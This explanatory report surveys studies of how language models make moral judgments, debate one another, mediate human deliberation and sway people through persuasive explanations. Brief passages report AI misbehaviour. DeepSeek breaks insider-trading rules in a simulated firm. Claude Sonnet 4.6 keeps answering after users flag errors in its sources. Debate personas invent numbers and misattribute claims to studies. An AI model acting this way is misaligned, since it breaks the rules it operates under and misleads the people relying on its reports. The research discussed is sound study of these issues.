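Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered the customer's question, whatever the stakes. But it often kept doing so after the customer had asked for the link and the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors. A test of stability alone would have missed this problem. GPT-5.4 always followed such clarifications in the finance scenario, but its answers varied with the wording when the case was ambiguous.

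Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario. These are worst cases from only three scenarios, so they don't show how large the change typically is.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) found much more stable verdicts in GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Ten pairs are too few to be reassuring, since a model that changed its verdict on 20% of pairs would still have about a 38% chance of giving the same verdict on at least nine of the ten. A yes-or-no verdict also has fewer ways to change. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 42% of the changes caused by rewriting didn't affect whether the narrator was to blame,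 such as a change from blaming only the narrator to blaming everyone.

Neither study repeats the switch to the third person, so newer models may handle it better or worse. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The 2026 paper itself is more favourable, concluding that models know a good deal about morality and reason well when researchers ask in a better way. Both could be true, but members of the public won't know how to ask that way.

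### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether nine language models hesitate over hard moral choices, as people often do. The models were given choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't receive it is likely to die within a year. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

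In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. Each model judged 14 pairs 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. Across the pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models.

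Larger differences appeared when the considerations conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people and the models compared patients who were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People usually put age first, but could favour an older patient over a young heavy drinker whose cancer was in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Such absolute priorities work like the utility classes in hypothetical retrospection.

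In further cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose the patient that most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours the patient could work, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it at similar rates across the pairs, while the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. A similar pattern appears in choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models share people's average preferences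 but express them almost without exception.

It isn't obvious that an adviser should flip coins as often as people do. Someone may flip a coin because two patients have equal claims, or because she doesn't want to be responsible for a death. But if a model always names a patient, its answers don't show that many people would find the choice hard.

Fine-tuning made models choose a coin flip more often, but mostly in different cases from people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. Before fine-tuning, none of the models ever chose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Afterwards they did so fairly often, and the most accurate, Qwen3-14B, predicted 65.8% of decisions correctly, up from 45.2%. But over 60% of the models' coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and the models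 missed over 75% of the coin flips that people chose.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models are badly calibrated about when to hesitate. The test is harsher than it sounds, because the models didn't know whose decision they were predicting. If 25% of people would flip a coin for a certain pair of patients, and a model also does so in 25% of its runs, the model has the right rate, but 75% of its coin flips will still be compared with people who picked a patient.

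### Why a spread of answers is not a credence

How often a model recommends one patient over another depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The software raises each possible word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model giving one-word answers recommends one patient in 70% of its runs at a temperature of 1, it will recommend that patient in about 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. A 70% share therefore doesn't show that the model is 70% confident in the moral view behind its choice, since adjusting the temperature is no reason to change that confidence.

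Temperature can have a large effect. Libert and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3.1 in a simulated trading firm where it could profit from inside information. DeepSeek broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, while GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every temperature. In the kidney study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 nearly always chose the coin at a temperature of 2, but they also produced a lot of gibberish at that setting.

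Giving the same answer on repeated runs doesn't show moral certainty. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely varied its choice in the first kidney experiment, but it preferred a different patient in 5 of the 14 pairs when Dickerson and colleagues described the patients in the opposite order.

Real moral uncertainty doesn't always make verdicts vary. The caseworker who is torn between the harm-focused and family-rights theories can weigh the two and recommend support for the boy every time.

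The spread is still useful as a warning, because a user who asks the same question several times can learn from it whether her case is close to a boundary between verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and measured the spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A 12–3 split between two verdicts gives about 0.31. At an entropy of 0.05, the estimated chance that rewriting a post would change its verdict was 15–25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35–55%. Verdicts that blamed no one changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party.

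If nine runs out of ten recommend support for the boy, the caseworker knows that an eleventh would probably do the same, but she won't learn which values produced the recommendation. She can see from her credences that it depends on how seriously she takes family rights.

Asking the model which moral theory it used may not fill this gap. Madur had models label each verdict with an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of duty. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changed the label in 9% to 19% of scenarios but the verdict in only 1% to 9%, so the label often changed while the verdict stayed the same. A more practical check is to also give the model the other side's account. If S's husband and her parents each wrote an account and the model's recommendations differed, the family could find the facts that appear in only one account, add them to the other, and ask the model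 again.

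## Deliberation among language models, and among people with a model's help

A caseworker who gives a model both sides' accounts of a dispute still gets advice from only one model. She could instead have several models argue about the boy's case from different moral viewpoints, and read their debate before deciding. Or she and her colleagues could discuss the case while a model drafts a statement of what they agree on. Either method can produce agreement, but how much she should rely on it depends on how it was reached.

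### How a debate among models runs

One model can play every part in a debate if the software sends it separate instructions for each role. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used OpenAI's o3 this way to simulate a panel on medical ethics. Each persona's instructions list its central principle, the questions it usually asks, its criteria for deciding and the arguments it avoids.

The debate has three stages. Each persona makes an opening statement about the same case and fixed list of options. It then reads the other statements and replies. Finally, it votes in a secret ballot and gives its reasons. Some other designs end with private reflection, in which each model writes down its view without showing it to the others. A model that went along with the group only during the discussion may then return to its earlier position.

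Such a panel resembles a parliament of moral theories, but its members argue about the merits of the options instead of trading votes.

In Zohny's case, a regional health system in England expects 58 patients to need ventilators but has only 32. Six personas debated four rules for allocating the ventilators. Zohny then replaced two of the personas and reran the debate with the same facts.

| Rule | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
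|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival, with ventilators reassigned if a patient gets worse | Intensive care nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Best chance of survival, with a weighted lottery to break ties | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
| Best chance of survival at the start, with no reassignment | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
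| Extra points for essential workers | None | None |

The lottery rule won four votes to two both times, but with different supporters. Three of the four continuing personas changed their votes, although the number given in the paper's abstract is four. Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome.

One debate per panel is too little evidence that the new members changed the other personas' votes. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some votes might have changed even with the same members. If each continuing persona had a 40% chance of voting differently in a second run, at least three of the four would do so about 18% of the time. Repeating each debate many times would show how much of the change came from the new members.

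Judging from the transcripts, there was one good reason for the change and one bad one. The legal adviser claimed that no English legal authority supports withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. If that is correct, the nurse and the consequentialist had a good reason to abandon the first rule. But the consequentialist justified its new vote by putting numbers on lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma without supporting data. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist also misattributed claims to published studies.

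A hospital committee could still use such a debate to find questions to investigate. For example, the disability-rights advocate objected that researchers had validated the survival scores on people without disabilities. The committee can check that claim regardless of how the panel voted.

### Combining scores without discussion

Someone who distrusts discussion among models can instead combine their separate answers with a formula. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Several models scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for moral acceptability under five approaches: justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

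The method assumes that, under each approach, every case is either acceptable or unacceptable. A model's scores for acceptable cases cluster around one typical value, and its scores for unacceptable cases cluster around another. Each cluster follows a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody tells the program which cases are acceptable or what the typical values are, so it estimates both in alternating steps:

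- Using its current guess at each model's typical scores, it calculates the probability that each case is acceptable.
- Using those probabilities as weights, it recalculates each model's typical scores.

These steps repeat until the numbers stabilize. A model gets more weight if its scores differ widely between the two kinds of case and vary little within each kind.

| Model | Typical score if acceptable (spread) | Typical score if unacceptable (spread) |
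|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 (0.13) | 0.42 (0.14) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 (0.16) | 0.40 (0.14) |

Suppose acceptable and unacceptable cases are equally common, and GPT-4o-mini gives a case a score of 0.65 while Llama gives it 0.40. GPT-4o-mini's score is about 4.3 times as likely if the case is acceptable as if it is not, and Llama's is about 0.61 times as likely. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a 72% probability that the case is acceptable. The average of the two scores is 0.525, which is close to undecided.

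To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Its extreme scores dominated the plain average but had little effect on the formula's result, which shows that the formula can discount noise. Shared bias is harder to discount because the formula treats the models' errors as independent. If a second copy of GPT-4o-mini also gave the case 0.65, the probability would rise from 72% to about 92%, although the copy adds no information.

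The formula also measures reliability by how well a model fits the pattern in the group's scores. A model whose scores differed because they reflected something the others missed would look unreliable. Yuan and colleagues accept that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and they offer the consensus as a reference rather than the truth. But they also retrained models to match it. They adjusted how Llama 2 13B represents the words for the theories on which it differed most from the group. Its agreement with the consensus rose from 38 to 59 on duty and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism, on a scale from 0 to 100.

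They take such improvements as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. But the improvements show only that the consensus is regular enough for a model to learn, and a widely shared prejudice could be just as regular. When they pooled four Llama models with little in common, the same training made the weakest one agree with the group slightly less. The method therefore seems to need some existing agreement.

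### What discussion does to a verdict

Discussion can move a whole group's judgments in one direction, whereas pooling leaves each model's judgment unchanged. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, alone and in groups of two or three copies. The groups discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment, and then each copy reflected privately. Throughout, the models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit.

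Groups gave higher ratings than single models in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Across the six models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. For example, if a model alone rated the harm above 4 in 30% of its answers, it would do so in about 44% in a group. In "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, ratings did not change significantly. The effect varied in size between models, and for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

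Groups of people also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Keshmirian and colleagues cite evidence that this happens because people in groups give more weight to consequences. They argue that the models shift for other reasons, such as giving less weight to moral rules or becoming more impartial. The numbers behind this explanation are hard to interpret because they write that impartial concern for everyone rose across the models, but their table has negative values for five of the six.

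Simple conformity cannot explain the shift. In the simplest mathematical account of group opinion, each member moves towards a weighted average of everyone's views. Two models that rate an act 3 and 5 must then end between 3 and 5, and if they give each other equal weight, they both end at 4. The group's average would stay the same, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that it rose. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of models moved outside the range of their starting opinions, which is an even clearer departure from averaging.

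The copies may have persuaded one another, perhaps because it is easy to keep adding arguments for saving more lives. But they also wrote much more about each dilemma than a model that answered alone. Having a single model reconsider its own answer six times would help separate these explanations. If its ratings rose as much, the extra reasoning would explain the result without discussion between models.

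### Who changes position

When different models debate, the rules for taking turns affect which of them gives way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. In the parallel version, two models gave verdicts at the same time, then read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the sequential version, the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own.

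In the parallel debates between Claude and GPT-4.1, the models agreed immediately on 66% of the posts. On the other 339 posts, Claude changed its verdict 282 times (83%) and GPT-4.1 only 31 times (9%). GPT-4.1 changed its verdict even less often against Gemini, 6 times in 464 disagreements, while Gemini changed its verdict 412 times.

GPT-4.1 seemed to stick to its positions more firmly than the other models, except when it answered second, when it tended to follow Claude. The two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts when Claude answered first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. They agreed more often than that when neither could see the other's answer, so Claude may even have moved away from GPT-4.1's position.

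Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated these tendencies with a statistical model that accounts for each model's usual verdicts and the content of each post. If one other model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give it too were multiplied by 9.2, which would raise a 20% chance to about 70%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly responded to earlier speakers in the same round.

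Changing the instructions affected how often the models switched verdicts, but not which model switched least often. When the instructions made consensus as important as finding the right verdict, all three models switched more often but did not agree more often. They seem to have switched to each other's verdicts, and so still disagreed.

The models in these debates are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. Still, the reversal in GPT-4.1's behaviour is too large to be noise. An agency that used a sequential panel could get a different recommendation about the boy by changing the order in which the models respond. Having each model answer separately first would preserve some independence, as it does for people.

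### One model in several roles

If one model plays every role, giving each role different instructions may not produce different viewpoints. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) calls this problem artificial consensus and studies it through 120 debates on two policy questions. The first was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options were an intensive programme with small caseloads and frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The second was how cities should make housing affordable, and the options were rent control, looser building rules and more public housing.

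In each run, three "champions" argued for one option each. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator was instructed to judge by a particular value, such as security, practicality or simplicity. The small model Mistral-7B played every part in some runs, while in the others each evaluator was a different small model.

Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration. If *m* of the seven evaluators choose the most popular option, it equals

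(*m* − 7/3) ÷ (7 − 7/3).

It is 100% if all seven agree and about 14% if they split as evenly as possible (3–2–2). The table also converts each average back into votes.

| Question | One model in every role | A different model for each evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (about 5.6 votes of 7) | 46.1% (about 4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (about 4.5 votes) | 22.9% (about 3.4 votes) |

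Using different models therefore moved about one of the seven votes away from the favourite. On child welfare this rarely affected the result, as the intensive programme won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with several. On housing, public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With several models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, looser building rules won 3, and 5 were tied.

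Much of the agreement in the single-model runs probably reflects Mistral-7B's preferences. In the mixed groups, Mistral-7B played one champion and, of the seven evaluators, the one concerned with practicality. As an evaluator, it chose the intensive programme in 94% of runs and public housing in 91%, the same options that had won almost every time when it played all the parts. Its role as champion doesn't explain both results, because it argued for public housing on one question but for standard practice on the other. But Sela tried only one model as the baseline, and another might have produced less agreement.

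More disagreement is useful to a policymaker only if it comes from the values she wants to compare. Three of the evaluators had the same instructions to prioritise security but still differed. One consistently preferred established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela sees this as further evidence for using different models. It also means that some of the added disagreement reflects differences between the models rather than what a concern for security implies.

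To correct for such drift, Sela had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its assigned value. Evaluators that scored higher got more weight. First-choice concentration fell to 40.8% on child welfare but rose to 26.6% on housing, where the two most faithful evaluators tended to favour looser building rules. The weighting changed the overall winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without it.

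Some agreement on child welfare may also be reasonable, since the intensive programme gives every family more help. Sela rewrote the descriptions to make the options equally appealing, and concentration hardly changed, at 48.6%. Sela concludes that the champions' debate had persuaded the evaluators. A better test would be to have evaluators vote without reading the debate, because the programme could be the best option however anyone describes it.

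### Telling good reasons from conformity and shared training

Models may agree because the arguments are good, because some models follow others, or because their training gave them the same leanings. The final vote looks the same in each case, so researchers need to change something about the debate and see whether the models still agree.

| Change to the debate | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Record each model's verdict before the debate | Whether the debate produced the agreement at all |
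| Ask each model again without showing it any replies | How many verdicts would have changed anyway |
| Show the other model's verdict but not its argument | Whether the argument made any difference |
| Attach a valid argument in some runs and an irrelevant one in others | Whether models respond to the quality of the argument |
| Remove the fact on which the winning argument depends | Whether that argument is what supports the verdict |

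Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of the Reddit posts before any exchange, so conformity did not cause that agreement. But GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator in 79% of posts and Claude did so in 56%. If each had cleared narrators at random at those rates, both would have cleared the narrator in 0.79 × 0.56 ≈ 44% of posts. Much of their agreement could therefore come from a shared leniency towards narrators. People disagreed sharply about these posts, which makes it less likely that the right verdict was obvious.

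The evidence for conformity is strongest in small models. In an earlier version of Sela's system, the evaluators read criticisms of their positions and switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if nobody had supported it. In another version, a single relevant counterargument was enough to unsettle their positions. But when Sela had them reread their own reasoning and check it against their assigned value, none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position unchanged or abandon it entirely, and notes that larger models can weigh an argument and reject it.

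Sachdeva and van Nuenen found some signs that the models respond to each other's reasons. They had another model identify up to five values in each explanation, such as honesty or personal autonomy. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal freedom after changing their verdicts. Persuasion could produce this pattern, but so could a model switching for no good reason, because it would still need to justify its new verdict and the easiest justification to write would be the one it had just read.

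Developers train their models on much of the same text, so using models from different developers is a weaker check on the effects of shared training than it seems. Comparing the models with people from different backgrounds would help more. If the models agree on a question that still divides informed people, a caseworker should ask which side's reasons are missing from the models' debate.

### A model that drafts for people

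Deliberation among people brings in knowledge that no model has, but it is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a US public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting rule, but the process took 20 years.

A system called the Habermas Machine is an attempt to speed up part of this work. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups of people with different views. A session runs as follows:

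1. Each participant writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, which might number 32.
3. A second model predicts from each participant's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software treats these predicted rankings as votes and selects the winning drafts.
5. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top.
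6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements. The participants rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the original.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 distinguishes the system from an ordinary chatbot asked for a summary. The developers tested the system with different parts removed and found that the election contributed most to participants' approval of the statements.

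Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote wins. The method can also settle the voting cycles that can arise in a parliament of theories. Suppose three participants rate draft A at 7 out of 10 and draft B at 5, while two others rate A at 2 and B at 6. Draft A wins by three votes to two, although draft B has a higher average rating (5.4 against 5) and nobody strongly dislikes B.

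An earlier version of the system could use ratings instead, choosing either the draft with the highest average or the draft whose lowest rating was highest. Both rules would select B. But averaging assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and expected choiceworthiness faces the same problem when moral theories use different scales. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that participants could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft. Rankings avoid both problems but ignore how strongly people feel, so under the Schulze method the minority depends on the language model to write drafts that the majority also likes.

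### What the experiments with people found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 participants. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the system's statements at just over 56%. The system produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

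Revising the statements after critique increased approval further, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more weight than that. Minority members may have written more useful critiques, or the system may weight objections more heavily than approval. Whether the extra weight is fair depends on whether the aim is to represent the group or to find terms that everyone can accept.

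Groups were also less divided after sessions with the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions, so the drafting and critique added something that an exchange of opinions did not. The developers found similar results in a representative sample of the UK population. It is less clear whether participants had understood each other's reasons or had moved towards a well-written compromise. Asking them afterwards to explain the best argument for the other side would help to distinguish the two, as would giving some groups an equally polished statement that ignored what they had written.

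### Whether this is deliberation

Participants in these sessions never speak to one another. They can criticise a draft, but they can't ask another participant what she meant or hear the answer to an objection. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to assess how democratic such systems are, describes the process as a very controlled form of deliberation that still encourages people to move beyond their first opinions.

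This matters most when one person knows something the others do not. Suppose the boy's case conference used the Habermas Machine, and one colleague wrote that she had met the violent partner and thought the risk was 60%. A good draft would include what she saw, but the system selects drafts for predicted approval, so it might pick one that reduces her account to "some members have concerns about safety". Everybody could endorse that sentence without learning why she was worried, whereas at an ordinary meeting somebody would probably ask her.

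Several critics object to the aim of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe points out that Habermas himself does not make consensus the goal that should structure a discussion. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart warn that technical solutions can remove the politics from political disagreements and bypass the organisations that represent people. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

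The objection to consensus is persuasive for public debate, where a clear account of a disagreement can be more useful than a statement most people can sign. It is weaker when a group has to act. The case conference must recommend something about the boy, and a draft with acceptable terms could help if it also records the objections.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues respond to the concern about hidden choices by separating the stages where unfairness could enter. The language model might write drafts that neglect some views, the prediction model might misjudge some people's rankings, or the voting rule might favour the majority. The voting rule is the easiest to inspect and change, and a designer could use it to give minorities more weight. They propose stating principles of fairness for every stage and monitoring whether the models follow them. They discuss only a mediator that drafts statements,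 and leave gathering opinions and managing live conversation to other people or systems.

They also consider whether the method could work for very large groups. They draw on the political scientist James Fishkin's idea that democratic processes struggle to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. A national vote gives everyone equal influence but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows careful discussion among only a few members. A model can read thousands of opinions quickly, so drafting no longer limits the size of the group.

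*Habermolt* (2026) points out that deliberation still takes participants' time, because they have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save time but bring back the problems of debate among models. A representative might follow whichever model spoke first, as GPT-4.1 did, or replace its client's view with a preference from its training. It would also have only the information its client had given it in advance. If the boy's teacher mentioned an aunt who could take him in, a caseworker at the meeting might change her mind, while her representative would have to predict what she would think.

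## What narrative explanations and moral advice do to people's decisions

A caseworker may arrive at the boy's case conference having already read a model's advice about him and a fluent explanation of it. Designers often hope that explanations will help people use such advice well, as Vlek and colleagues did when they turned crime networks back into stories for judges. Experiments give some reason to doubt this, because explanations have led people to follow a model more often without making their decisions measurably more accurate, and conversations with a model have shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks.

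### Explanations that defend every prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked half of their 320 participants to judge whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, and the other half to judge whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person, such as age, education and working hours, and a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A quarter of the participants saw only this. The rest also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the extremely persuasive style, the researchers asked GPT-4o to use propaganda and logical fallacies. Every participant made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right.

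One description was of a married 28-year-old manager with a degree, capital gains of about $32,000 and a working week of only 28 hours. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Her short hours are a reason to doubt the prediction, but GPT-4o explained them away in all three versions of its explanation. The neutral version mentioned executive bonuses, the persuasive version a high hourly wage, and the extreme version a clever balance of work and life. The extreme version also described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The neutral version was neutral only in tone, since it also argued for the prediction.

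The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). If the conditions had no effect on accuracy, differences at least this large would still occur about 44% of the time. The explanations did affect reliance, or how often a person follows a recommendation, whether or not it is correct (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03).

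| What participants saw | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | Participants more accurate than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 24 of 80 |
| With a neutral explanation | Higher (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 |
| With a persuasive explanation | Higher, but short of significance (p < 0.09) | 18 of 80 |
| With an extremely persuasive explanation | No significant difference | 19 of 80 |

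The extreme style may simply have put people off. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant.

Further analysis, not planned in advance, suggests why the extra reliance did not help. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, especially when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations increased their reliance on incorrect predictions as much as on correct ones, and in some cases more.

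Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person follows 90% of its correct predictions and 60% of its incorrect ones. With two possible answers, she is right whenever she follows a correct prediction or rejects an incorrect one, so her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If explanations raise both rates by 5 percentage points, her accuracy rises to 77%. If they raise the rate for correct predictions by 5 points but the rate for incorrect ones by 12, her accuracy stays at about 75%.

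This experiment could have missed a gain of 2 points. Each condition produced about 1,600 judgments, so chance alone can easily create a gap of 3 points between conditions. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from such explanations, but not against a small one.

The explanations also made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People took much longer to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. The analysis of response times was also unplanned, and the times varied widely. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and got texts that differed in persuasiveness in much the same way, so they expect similar results with newer models. They have not yet tested those texts on people.

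### Understanding a model and knowing when to doubt it

An explanation can succeed at one task and fail at another. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, wanted to help people understand why a model made a prediction. They started from SHAP, a method that takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and attributes a share of it to each fact the model used. If the average child's predicted risk were 6% and the boy's 20%, SHAP might attribute 8 of the 14 extra percentage points to the neglect reports, 4 to his mother's arrest and 2 to the eviction.

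Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important ones. Over 90% of the general audience they surveyed found the stories convincing. In another survey, people played a bank employee reviewing a model's assessments of loan applicants. They answered questions about the model's reasoning correctly more often after reading a story than after seeing a chart of SHAP values. But as Marusich and colleagues point out, the stories did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's.

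A convincing story is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Martens and colleagues showed people stories about both correct and incorrect predictions, and a good account of why a model made a mistake can be as convincing as one of why it succeeded. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes a narrative, which includes causes and effects, from a description that only restates the scores in prose. A narrative's causal claims can go beyond its evidence. For example, SHAP can show that the eviction raised the boy's score, but not that losing his home put him in danger.

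Understanding the model could still help a caseworker who has information the model lacks. If she learns that the arrest added 4 points, and she knows the police dropped the charge, she has a specific reason to discount the score. Participants in the 2026 experiment could not benefit this way because they had the same table of facts as GPT-4o.

Displaying a model's uncertainty has worked better. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people similar tasks about income, credit and school results. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of how uncertain it was. People who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction, and their confidence was a better guide to when they were right. In a second experiment, people performed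 similarly with several ways of displaying the uncertainty.

The likely reason is that a display of uncertainty differs from case to case. Suppose a model is right in 90% of one half of its cases and 60% of the other half, or 75% overall. A person who can tell the halves apart can follow the model in the first and use her own judgment in the second. If she is right 65% of the time in the second half, her overall accuracy is 77.5%, better than the model's. An explanation that supports every prediction does not help her tell the halves apart.

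The experiment gave this method unusually favourable conditions. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the model's probabilities varied. Before showing anyone the estimates, they used the correct answers to make sure the estimates were good. They warn that this approach is not meant for real use. A child protection agency could calibrate its tool only on past cases, so its display would probably be less reliable.

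All these tasks had known answers, such as whether a student passed, and none was a moral choice. No record can show whether it was right to remove the boy. The experiments bear on how a caseworker should use the 20% risk of harm, but they don't show how an explanation would affect the weight she gives to keeping a family together.

### Advisers with a moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied moral judgment directly, using two advisers built from GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties and the other from overall well-being, as a utilitarian would. There was reason to doubt that either would be persuasive, because people tend to distrust algorithms on moral questions and moral judgments depend heavily on emotion. But people may also be less defensive with a machine that seems to have no agenda.

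To measure the effect, Lyu and colleagues used 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them, the harm leads to a better overall result, so duty and utilitarianism conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm under either view. If *R*₁ is the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the harm, and *R*₂ is the share of the second ten, the standard formulas are

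*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₁ and *D* = *R*₁ ÷ (1 − *U*).

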